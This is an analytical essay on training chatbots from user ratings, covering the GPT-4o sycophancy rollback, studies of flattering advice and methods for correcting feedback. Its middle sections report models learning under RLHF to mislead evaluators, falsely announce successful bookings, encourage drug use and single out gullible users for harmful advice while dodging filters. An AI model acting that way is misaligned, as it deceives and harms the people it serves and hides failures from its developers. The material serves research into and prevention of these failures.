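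### What disagreement among annotators did to Meta's reward models

Nie and colleagues also tested how much inconsistent judgements matter. Three annotators independently chose the more engaging reply in each pair. The researchers trained reward models on different selections of those choices, then tested each model against single annotators' choices and against pairs on which all three annotators had agreed. The figures are for reward models that score one reply at a time.

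| Training data | Accuracy on single annotators' choices | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All choices, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One choice per pair, picked at random | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Disagreement did almost no harm in training, since models trained on conflicting choices did as well on the unanimous pairs as the model trained without conflicts. But it hid nearly all the improvement when the models were tested, so a team that checked its models only against single choices might have concluded that training had achieved nothing.

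Random error should behave this way in the classical model. Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is a matter of taste, and that tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement. Unanimous agreement also can't show whether all three annotators share a taste for flattery.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users quickly complained that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

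The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a change in how ChatGPT used its memory of users, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

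OpenAI has not shown that the thumbs reward caused the sycophancy. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says each change may have contributed. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI also does not report training the same model without the thumbs reward, which would isolate that reward's effect. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the other changes.

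Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a firmer account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that teams examining the update found it had given too much weight to conversations users liked, but that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. The April change can't explain flattery already present in March, although earlier training on users' preferences might.

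### Favourable trials and uneasy testers

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. But the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish in its praise. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks, so it had to weigh the staff's impressions against the good figures from the user test, and it decided to release the update based on those figures.

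The favourable trial suggests a quality gap rather than a prediction gap, because users reacted well, as expected from a reward built on their reactions. The trial was also a poor check on that reward, because OpenAI used thumbs up and thumbs down as one of its measures of success. The other two were users' choices between two replies and how much they used the product, and all three can rise together if people enjoy flattery.

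Yet users complained loudly within two days, which the trial had not predicted either. Many more people were now using the model, and those who complained in public were not a random sample of them. People may also enjoy a compliment in one reply but tire of compliments by the twentieth, and ratings of single replies would miss that change. OpenAI gives this explanation itself when it says that it did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time. The explanation fits the events, but the company published no data on how ratings changed with repeated use.

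Careless clicking is the survey error that explains the flattery least well. The flattery best fits the earlier example of users who read every reply but judge it partly by style. Weak satisficing is also plausible, because praise makes a good impression on someone who only skims. OpenAI's accounts don't cover how closely people read replies before rating them, so they can't be used to tell these two explanations apart.

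OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some updates early, although volunteers may not be typical users.

### Continued use of ratings since 2025

Neither company stopped training on users' reactions after these failures. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on choices between two replies, which ChatGPT asked users to make millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied on it heavily improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using these signals in later updates because users liked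 the results, although some colleagues had warned that overuse could make the model unsafe.

Because comparisons leave a taste for flattery untouched, switching from thumbs to pairs would not by itself prevent what happened in April.

Commercial pressure encourages companies to use these signals more. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

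## What attentive users still misjudge

Krosnick's theory of satisficing assumes that a respondent who took all four steps with care would report her opinion correctly. That is usually enough in an opinion survey, because the researcher wants to know her opinion. A chatbot developer also needs ratings to reflect whether replies are true and harmless, but a user can accurately report that she liked a reply that is false or harmful.

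Closer attention will not help a user who cannot check a fact, cannot see what the chatbot did, or feels the consequences only after rating the reply. Flattery is harder to classify, because the user can see the whole reply and may simply like it.

### Errors that users cannot see

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how well people check a language model's answers. The researchers used RLHF to train a model on two tasks that a computer could mark, answering questions and writing programs. Expert evaluators, recruited from universities and the freelancing site Upwork, then judged the model's work from before and after training. Training made the model better at convincing them that wrong answers were right. Paid experts have more reason to look closely than someone pressing a thumbs button, though they might have caught more errors with more time.

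Hidden actions cause a similar problem. Suppose a chatbot tries to book a restaurant table and fails. If it admits this, 10 per cent of users give a thumbs up. If it announces a successful booking, 80 per cent of those who believe it give a thumbs up, and nobody who knows the truth does. When a share $k$ of users find out before rating, the false announcement earns a thumbs up from

$$0.8\,(1-k)$$

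of them. That beats the honest reply unless more than 87.5 per cent find out in time. A diner who rates the reply on the spot will find out at the restaurant.

### Four settings with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a chatbot trains on ratings like these. Language models played all the users and gave all the ratings.

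| Setting | The simulated user | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Described a temptation, such as going back to heroin | Support for giving in | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking | Asked for a booking and could not see that the booking tool had failed | Any reply that did not mention the error | To announce false bookings, carry on as if nothing had failed, or talk the user out of booking |
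| Advice | Was unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time | A pleasant experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asked a question that revealed an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In most settings, a small version of Meta's Llama 3 played the user and scored each reply from the user's point of view. Williams and colleagues found it unrealistic as a user in the advice setting, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini there. In each round, they simulated thousands of conversations and labelled the best-scoring sixteenth as thumbs up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on those labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, the algorithm that learns from single marks, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising.

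The chatbot had already had safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere, with some lapses in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the trained chatbot suggested taking a break. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling free and amazing, which may have been an honest description of that day.

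The researchers had set up the simulated users to reward such replies, so high ratings were expected. The surprise was how quickly training found these replies, despite the chatbot's safety training and with only chance variation in its replies to learn from.

### When 2 per cent of users are susceptible

Because not everyone who confides in a chatbot wants encouragement to relapse, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which as few as 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot also received notes on each user's history, which portrayed the susceptible users as gullible and the others as independent.

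The trained chatbot gave harmful advice to the gullible users and sound advice to nearly everyone else. In one example, two versions of a chef called Mateo send the same message about shouting at a colleague and at his wife. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff were incompetent and that his wife should be more submissive.

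A simple example shows why training can reach this result. Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible, and 80 per cent of ordinary users approve of sound advice but only 30 per cent of susceptible users do. Average approval is then 79.0 per cent. Suppose also that 10 per cent of ordinary users and 90 per cent of susceptible users approve of harmful advice. Giving harmful advice to everyone would lower the average to 11.6 per cent, but giving it only to susceptible users would raise it to 80.2 per cent, which a developer looking at the average would see as a small improvement.

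In a poll, 2 per cent of respondents can move a percentage by at most two points, but in training the same share of users can determine how the chatbot treats people like them. The chatbot needs some way to recognise them, which the experiment's notes made easy. In follow-up tests with half the users susceptible, it could also learn to target them from arbitrary traits, subtle differences in the first message, or their next reply, though it sometimes told the groups apart a little less well. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

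### Safety training and filters as remedies

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. The tests were also poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. Training on exploitable ratings often left the scores unchanged, and when 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the scores matched those from before training.

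Filtering the training data worked better. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot could train on them. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter identified most harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from announcing bookings that did not exist, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. It told one user who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles can be tiring. Such a remark is much harder for a filter or a user to flag than a false booking announcement.

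### The case for simulated users

Williams and colleagues give several reasons for not using real people. Releasing each new version, collecting ratings and retraining would have been expensive. Doing this with a chatbot that might encourage drug use also raises obvious ethical problems. They argue that their simulated ratings need to be realistic only for a small minority of users, since 2 per cent was enough. They also point to their experiment with expert evaluators, which found similar effects in real people when less was at stake.

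The argument about minorities of users is the strongest, and some real users almost certainly do reward bad advice. But the experiments cannot establish how many do, how consistently, or whether a commercial chatbot could identify them. The results from expert evaluators support a narrower claim, that training can exploit errors people miss, because those evaluators were not vulnerable users choosing comfort over good advice.

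### Real people and flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026; preprint October 2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested flattering replies on people. They first compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

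Three preregistered experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves as the poster in one of four quarrels adapted from the forum, where other members had again judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to take their side or not. The table gives the estimated effect of a flattering reply, in points on a seven-point scale.

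| | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | Imagined quarrel, "human" or "AI" adviser | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

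Flattery lowered willingness to apologise or make amends by about 28, 21 and 10 per cent, while quality ratings rose by 9 to 15 per cent. When people wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had been flattered.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for the higher ratings. Random clicking would have narrowed the gap between the groups, and people discussing their own quarrel had a reason to pay attention. Acquiescence does not explain the gap either, because both groups answered the same questions. The difference of half a point out of seven matters because it favours the same kind of reply each time.

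The first experiment also separates agreement from warmth, which Meta's trial with hearts could not do. Rated quality and willingness to make amends depended on whether the reply took the person's side, while a warm, human-sounding style had no significant effect on either. People trusted advice less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but flattery swayed them about as much.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval without a neutral reply, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from endorsement making them less so. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault in the quarrel, so some participants may have been right to think they owed no apology. The study recorded intentions straight after the conversation and did not follow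 the relationships afterwards.

### Claude conversations before and after acting on advice

Sharma and colleagues studied about 1.5 million real conversations from one week on Claude.ai in December 2025. One Claude model screened out plainly technical exchanges, and a stronger one graded the rest for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement to the chatbot, or hand over a personal decision or action. The researchers call these forms of "disempowerment potential" because one can seldom tell from a transcript what the person really values or does next.

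The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had given a thumbs up or down. About 80 per cent of these ratings were thumbs up. The last two columns compare conversations of each kind with that average.

| Risk | Severe cases in the random sample | Thumbs-up rate where the risk was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate where it seemed to have come true |
|---|---|---|---|
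| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgements handed over | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions handed over | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare overall, but moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. In typical cases, Claude confirmed a user's theory that relatives or officials were watching her, declared a partner "toxic", or wrote romantic messages word for word and told the user when to send them. Anthropic stresses that users were rarely passive, since they asked what to do and usually accepted the answer.

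The graders came within one severity level of human judgement more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is weak reassurance when the events are so rare. If they wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe case of false belief, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported cases.

Users gave high ratings before anyone acted, which fits the experiments on flattery. The pattern held across all topics, so it does not merely reflect generous ratings for personal conversations. But people who rely heavily on Claude may rate everything generously, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

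The fall in ratings after people acted is the most striking result, but it is partly due to the method. Sharma and colleagues identified many of these cases by expressions of regret, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message that Claude had drafted. Someone who writes that is unlikely to give a thumbs up. This approach would have missed people who were glad they sent a drafted message, and people who regretted it but never came back to say so. The researchers also compared different conversations rather than following the same users over time. Still, the result shows that some users reject advice after acting on it, which a rating given beforehand cannot record.

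People who had formed false beliefs kept giving high ratings, apparently because they never discovered the mistake, so collecting their ratings later would not have helped.

### Users' aims and the risk of paternalism

Each of these studies relies on a judge other than the user to decide that a reply was bad. The study of imagined quarrels relied on members of a Reddit forum, and the Claude study relied on a language model applying the researchers' definitions. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise research on sycophancy for not evaluating how people perceive the replies. Cheng and colleagues did ask people, and they found that people thought well of the flattering replies.

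A defender of user ratings can argue that the user's opinion should settle the matter. A woman who describes a quarrel at midnight may want comfort now and already plan to apologise in the morning, which an annotator reading the transcript would not know. If a developer discards her thumbs up because the reply was too soothing, it replaces her judgment of what is good for her with its own. Less agreement could also make chatbots seem less empathetic and less usable, as Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University warns in a letter to *Science* quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that the right amount of agreement depends on whether the user wants an adviser, an editor or an assistant, and that people often want several of these from one chatbot.

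Some evidence also suggests that people weigh what they hear. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the reasons were bad. But it also cites a study in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Sharma and colleagues say that study found no lasting benefit to their well-being.

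Sharma and colleagues take the danger of paternalism seriously. They hold that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI can disempower users by substituting its judgement for theirs, even when the aim is to help. They also accept that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer, which need not be harmful, as when patients defer to doctors.

One of the study's test prompts shows how hard it can be to judge whether a reply is disempowering. A user has a report due, has not eaten by one in the afternoon, and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply tells her to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to her. The study's grader counted the first reply as disempowering, while a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness scored it higher than the second. The higher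 score seems reasonable, since the user asked for a decision and the stakes were low.

A useful test for separating such cases is whether the user would withdraw her rating if she knew what had happened. If she would, correcting it serves her own aims.

| Case | What she would learn | Would she withdraw her thumbs up? |
|---|---|---|
| A false restaurant booking | She has no table | Almost certainly, since a table is what she asked for |
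| A drafted message to a former partner | How it felt to have sent it, and the response | Some users would, judging by their regret |
| Flattering advice about a quarrel | That outsiders think she was wrong | Unknown |
| A request to "just decide for me" | Nothing important | Probably not |

The simulated experiments cannot settle the dispute over users' aims, because the researchers chose those aims. The experiments do show how much damage training could do if a developer treated every rating as final. Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that people prefer replies that take their side, and that such replies change what people intend to do. The participants never learned the forum's verdict, so we don't know whether they would have stood by their ratings if they had. The Claude study comes closest to capturing users' second thoughts, but it covers only users who voiced them in the conversation.

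A user who believes that her relatives are spying on her might give Claude a thumbs up for confirming it. It is unclear whether she would withdraw the rating if shown evidence to the contrary, because she might reject any such evidence. A developer who ignores her rating overrules her on a question of fact, which is easier to justify than overruling her about how to spend an afternoon or whether to forgive a friend.

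## Ways of collecting and using ratings that reduce the errors

Developers can avoid some disputes over users' judgement by asking users about things they know at the time they are asked. They can also have experts check a small share of the ratings, or use the ratings for something other than a reward. These methods address different errors, and most do little about users' preference for flattery.

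### Asking a more specific question

A developer could replace the thumbs buttons below the explanation of the slow database query with a question such as "Did the new query return the right rows?" and the answers "yes", "no" and "I haven't tried it". The user can see the result, so her answer depends less on her manners or on how confident the explanation sounded. With the third answer available, people don't have to guess, and the developer knows whom to ask again. Krosnick's experiments suggest that some people who had run the query would also choose the third answer to save effort. The developer would then lose their answers, but this does less harm than collecting a careless "yes".

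Social media companies have tried many such questions on posts and videos. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 specialists from large platforms and research institutions. Several had found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?". Several also found it hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey used a scale with four positive options out of five: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". A similar scale might have separated good replies from excellent ones on the Chai app, where 84 per cent of ratings were the maximum four stars.

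A specific question can also favour the answer a company wants. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. A developer who liked warm replies could ask "Did this reply make you feel supported?" and get the result she hoped for. Developers could guard against this by choosing the question before they see which replies it favours.

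Specific questions also work when users compare two replies side by side. The comparison removes each user's baseline, and asking "Which reply is more accurate?" directs attention away from tone, though it may not do so enough. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the quality of the reply, not just their enjoyment of it, and still gave flattering replies higher marks.

### Random surveys in video feeds

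A user's clicks and survey answers can disagree about the same item. Meta mentions Facebook users who like a post and then say they want to see fewer such posts. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that addresses this problem. The company picks viewing sessions at random and asks viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video matches their interests. Its earlier rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3 per cent, so just over half of the videos they marked as matches were not matches according to viewers. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2 per cent. Its inputs included the main system's predictions of viewers' behaviour, so the survey partly served to establish how well clicks indicate interest.

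In a trial with more than 10 million users, adding the new model's score to the ranking raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4 per cent and cut low ones by 6.8 per cent. These results are weak evidence, because the model had been trained to predict answers to the same kind of survey. Engagement also rose by 5.2 per cent, which is more independent evidence, though it doesn't show that the extra viewing benefited people.

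Survey answers are scarce even on the largest platforms. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey on the Chinese video app Kuaishou that appears on about 0.5 per cent of views. Under 2 per cent of people respond, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. The researchers gave the survey its own small set of model parameters so that the far more numerous clicks would not outweigh it. A chatbot developer who mixed a few thousand survey answers with millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would face the same problem.

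Kuaishou shows the survey only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. This excludes people who have seen almost nothing, but also people who disliked the video enough to swipe it away at once. Similarly, a chatbot that asked for ratings only from users who had scrolled to the end of a reply would miss those who stopped reading before then.

Nonresponse can still bias ratings that are requested at random. To correct for this, Yu, Wen and colleagues at TikTok (*USM*, 2024) trained a second model to predict each user's probability of answering, then weighted each answer by the inverse of that probability. An answer from someone with a 2 per cent chance of responding therefore counts five times as much as one from someone with a 10 per cent chance.

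With weighting, TikTok's model gave a disliked video a higher dislike score than another video 76.6 per cent of the time, up from 74.2 per cent. In live tests, survey reports of sexual content fell by 1.4 per cent unweighted and 3.9 per cent weighted, so the measured benefit depended heavily on the weights. Like pollsters' weights, these weights can't correct for differences the model doesn't capture. Yu and colleagues leave the problem of random answers for future work.

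Surveys can reach people who rarely click on anything. *POPROX*, a news service for research, uses surveys partly for this reason, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025). The service measures each aspect of a reader's experience with a single question from an established scale, to save its unpaid volunteers time.

Platforms use a few survey answers to train models that predict what people would have said about every item. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If the relationship is linear, choosing items one standard deviation above average on the prediction would raise the survey answers by only 0.2 standard deviations. This can still help a recommender, which chooses among existing videos and, in Meta's case, gives the promising ones a modest boost. A chatbot in training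 writes new replies and can find ones that score well because the prediction is wrong. The evidence from recommenders therefore better supports using predicted survey answers to choose among a few replies than using them as a reward.

### Asking again when the outcome is known

A user who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the reply itself can influence her prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, identify this as a cause of misleading chatbots and propose collecting feedback after the consequences are visible. In one of their examples, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none on offer has it. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while one trained on hindsight feedback answered truthfully.

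The researchers simulated plausible consequences instead of waiting for real ones, collected feedback on them and trained on the results. *RLHS* reports that when people used the chatbots in an online study, the hindsight version helped them achieve their goals more often and earned higher satisfaction ratings. This is better evidence than a test on simulated users alone, although shopping suits the method because customers eventually learn what they bought.

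A developer could also ask real users for ratings later. In the restaurant example, if she asks the next morning, when 95 per cent of users have found out that the announcement was false, it gets a thumbs up from 4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the honest reply.

The later request has its own nonresponse bias, because people disappointed by the chatbot may have stopped using it. A delay also doesn't help with mistakes that people never discover, like the false beliefs in the Claude conversations.

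### What users write when a reply is wrong

Users often explain what is wrong without being asked. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users tried again with a clarification or correction in about 27 per cent of their messages, and expressed praise or satisfaction in 1.25 per cent.

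In one of their tests with planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how much detail such comments gave. Telling the smaller model only that the reply was wrong raised the share of errors it repaired from 49 to 60 per cent, while explaining how to fix the error raised it to 81 per cent. For the larger model, the corresponding figures were 86, 90 and 96 per cent. On this evidence, a bare thumbs down offers about a third of the benefit of a full explanation.

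Praise needs more caution. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, by Liu, Zhang and Choi, found that prompts whose replies drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, because users tended to praise the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, a collection from a site where people test chatbots, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get around safety training, so a developer who rewarded all praise would reward some of the attempts that worked. In WildChat, another collection, the prompts that led to praise were also the best written on average, so the problem depends partly on who uses the product.

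### The dispute over training on complaints

Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether complaints could improve a model. For conversations in which a user had complained, they had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write one better reply using the complaint and another after seeing only the original request. They trained two small models on each set of replies and scored them on short questions (MT-Bench) and on longer, more complex tasks (WildBench), which use different scales.

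| Model and source of conversations | Short questions: complaint ignored | Short questions: complaint used | Long tasks: complaint ignored | Long tasks: complaint used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of the four tests on short questions but hurt in all four on long tasks. The researchers suggest that long tasks already contain clear instructions, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following those instructions.

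Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the scoring. In their tests on real conversations, comments raised both models' repair rates, but a language model judging the revisions often preferred the one written without the comment. They then looked only at cases where, according to their automatic check, the revision written with the comment repaired the reply and the one written without it did not. The judge chose the repaired reply in 34 per cent of these cases for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller. Revisions written without a comment more often changed style than content, and the judge seemed to favour stylistic changes.

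These figures depend on the automatic check, whose chance-corrected agreement with a human reader (kappa) was only 0.24 on the real conversations. A perfect judge would have picked the "repaired" reply only 34 per cent of the time if the check had mislabelled about two-thirds of those cases. A kappa of 0.24 doesn't rule out an error rate that high, especially in cases selected because the check gave different verdicts on two similar replies. The results on planted errors are more reliable, because kappa there was 0.81. The judge preferred the repaired reply in 55 per cent of those cases for the larger model and 81 per cent for the smaller, so automated judges do miss real repairs.

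This bias could explain part of the earlier result but probably not all of it. Liu, Zhang and Choi used the same judge, GPT-4, for both kinds of question, so a constant bias against complaints would have lowered the scores on short questions too. The bias may be stronger on hard tasks, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models are worse at judging repairs they could not have made themselves. Human scores for the long tasks would help show how much of the result the bias explains.

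The two studies also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured repairs to the reply that drew the complaint, whereas training has to improve replies to people who have not complained yet. If a user receives a pasta recipe and then asks for a vegan one, her feedback helps to correct her own recipe, but a model trained on it might give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. A language model judged that only 48 per cent of the complaints in the real conversations would apply to everyone who asked the same question.

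### How much written feedback adds to training

Jin and colleagues found that complaints helped in training, but less than their headline results might suggest. They had a small Llama model rewrite replies that users had complained about, then trained the model to prefer the rewrites to the originals.

| | Before training | Rewrites that ignored the complaint | Rewrites that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
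| Win rate on WildChat users' requests | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| Win rate on a standard test, AlpacaEval | 20.9% | 34.7% | 35.2% |

Most of the gain on users' requests, and nearly all of it on the standard test, came simply from rewriting the replies. Language models were the judges in both tests. In a small human study, people preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's about 73 per cent of the time, but the study didn't test how much the complaints contributed to this.

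The results also depended on a filter in which Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard poor examples, including rewrites that scored below the original reply. Without the filter, training raised the user-based score by 2.5 points instead of 23.4, and the score on standard tests by 3.3 points instead of 17.7. The reward models thus strongly influenced which complaints were used in training. If they gave higher scores to long or confident replies, the filter would have kept complaints that led to such replies and dropped others.

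Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispensed with a reward model. They compare how likely the model was to write each token (a word or part of a word) before and after it sees the user's next message $o$. With $x$ for the conversation so far and $y_i$ for the $i$th token of the reply, the training signal is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

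Suppose a user demands a yes or no, gets "Yes, water is wet", and complains that she wanted only one word. Given the complaint, the model might assign "water" a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.6. The signal for that word is $\log(0.1/0.6) \approx -1.8$, so training makes it less likely in similar cases. The probability of "yes" doesn't change, so training leaves that word in place. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing, so a new topic isn't treated as a complaint.

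The gains were modest. Training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 14,000 conversations chosen for their feedback raised its AlpacaEval score from 49.3 to 51.9. With the same number of randomly chosen conversations it reached 50.7, and its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts.

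This method makes better use of what users say, but it doesn't check whether they should get what they ask for. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. In their simulations, a model learned one user's preferred style within 50 interactions and reversed it when the preference flipped. A user who keeps objecting to criticism could presumably teach the model to stop criticising her just as quickly.

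### Correcting ratings against expert judgements

Survey researchers also have cheap measures they can use on many people and accurate ones they can afford to use on only a few. They can combine the two through two-phase sampling, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1938. A health survey might ask 10,000 people how much they weigh and then weigh a random 300 of them. Researchers can use the difference between the reported and measured weights of those 300 to correct the other reports.

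A chatbot developer can use expert judgements to check user ratings, just as researchers can use a scale to check the weights people report. Suppose she has 10,000 ratings of confident replies and 10,000 of cautious ones. She picks 200 of each kind at random, and experts check whether each reply is correct and useful.

| | Confident replies | Cautious replies |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a thumbs up | 85% | 75% |
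| Good replies among those with a thumbs up | 119 of 170 (70%) | 135 of 150 (90%) |
| Good replies among those with a thumbs down | 6 of 30 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Corrected share of good replies | 62.5% | 77.5% |

For the confident replies, the corrected share is

$$0.85 \times 0.70 + 0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.625$$

Confident replies lead by ten points in the ratings, but after the correction cautious replies lead by 15 points, with a margin of error of about eight. Collecting more ratings would not have shown this reversal. The ratings add little to the comparison, because the 400 expert judgements alone would have given a margin of about nine points. Adding the 20,000 ratings improves the precision about as much as adding 100 more expert judgements would.

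The correction is more useful for labelling individual replies. The developer can replace the usual labels of 1 and 0 with the experts' percentages, so that a thumbs up counts as 0.7 for a confident reply and 0.9 for a cautious one. This reduces the reward for sounding confident while still using users' ratings to tell better replies from worse ones.

Experts should also judge some replies that nobody rated. Otherwise the correction applies only to the kinds of conversation in which people leave ratings. By treating "no rating" as a third category, the developer can estimate the quality of all replies, regardless of which users chose to rate them.

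The method can correct only for features she has thought to separate, and it repeats the experts' errors. Experts are good at checking a database query or a medical claim, but less good at judging whether someone needed comfort. For a restaurant booking, she doesn't need an expert because she can check the booking system's records.

### Redrawing the expert sample after each update

The percentages in the table describe one version of the chatbot. Training on the corrected labels rewards caution, so the next version may sound cautious even when it is wrong. Suppose 80 per cent of its cautious replies now get a thumbs up, but only 60 per cent of those are good, along with 30 per cent of the ones with a thumbs down. The old correction would give

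$$0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.40 = 0.80$$

The true figure is $0.80 \times 0.60 + 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.54$. The developer would report a rise from 77.5 to 80 per cent even though quality had fallen to 54 per cent.

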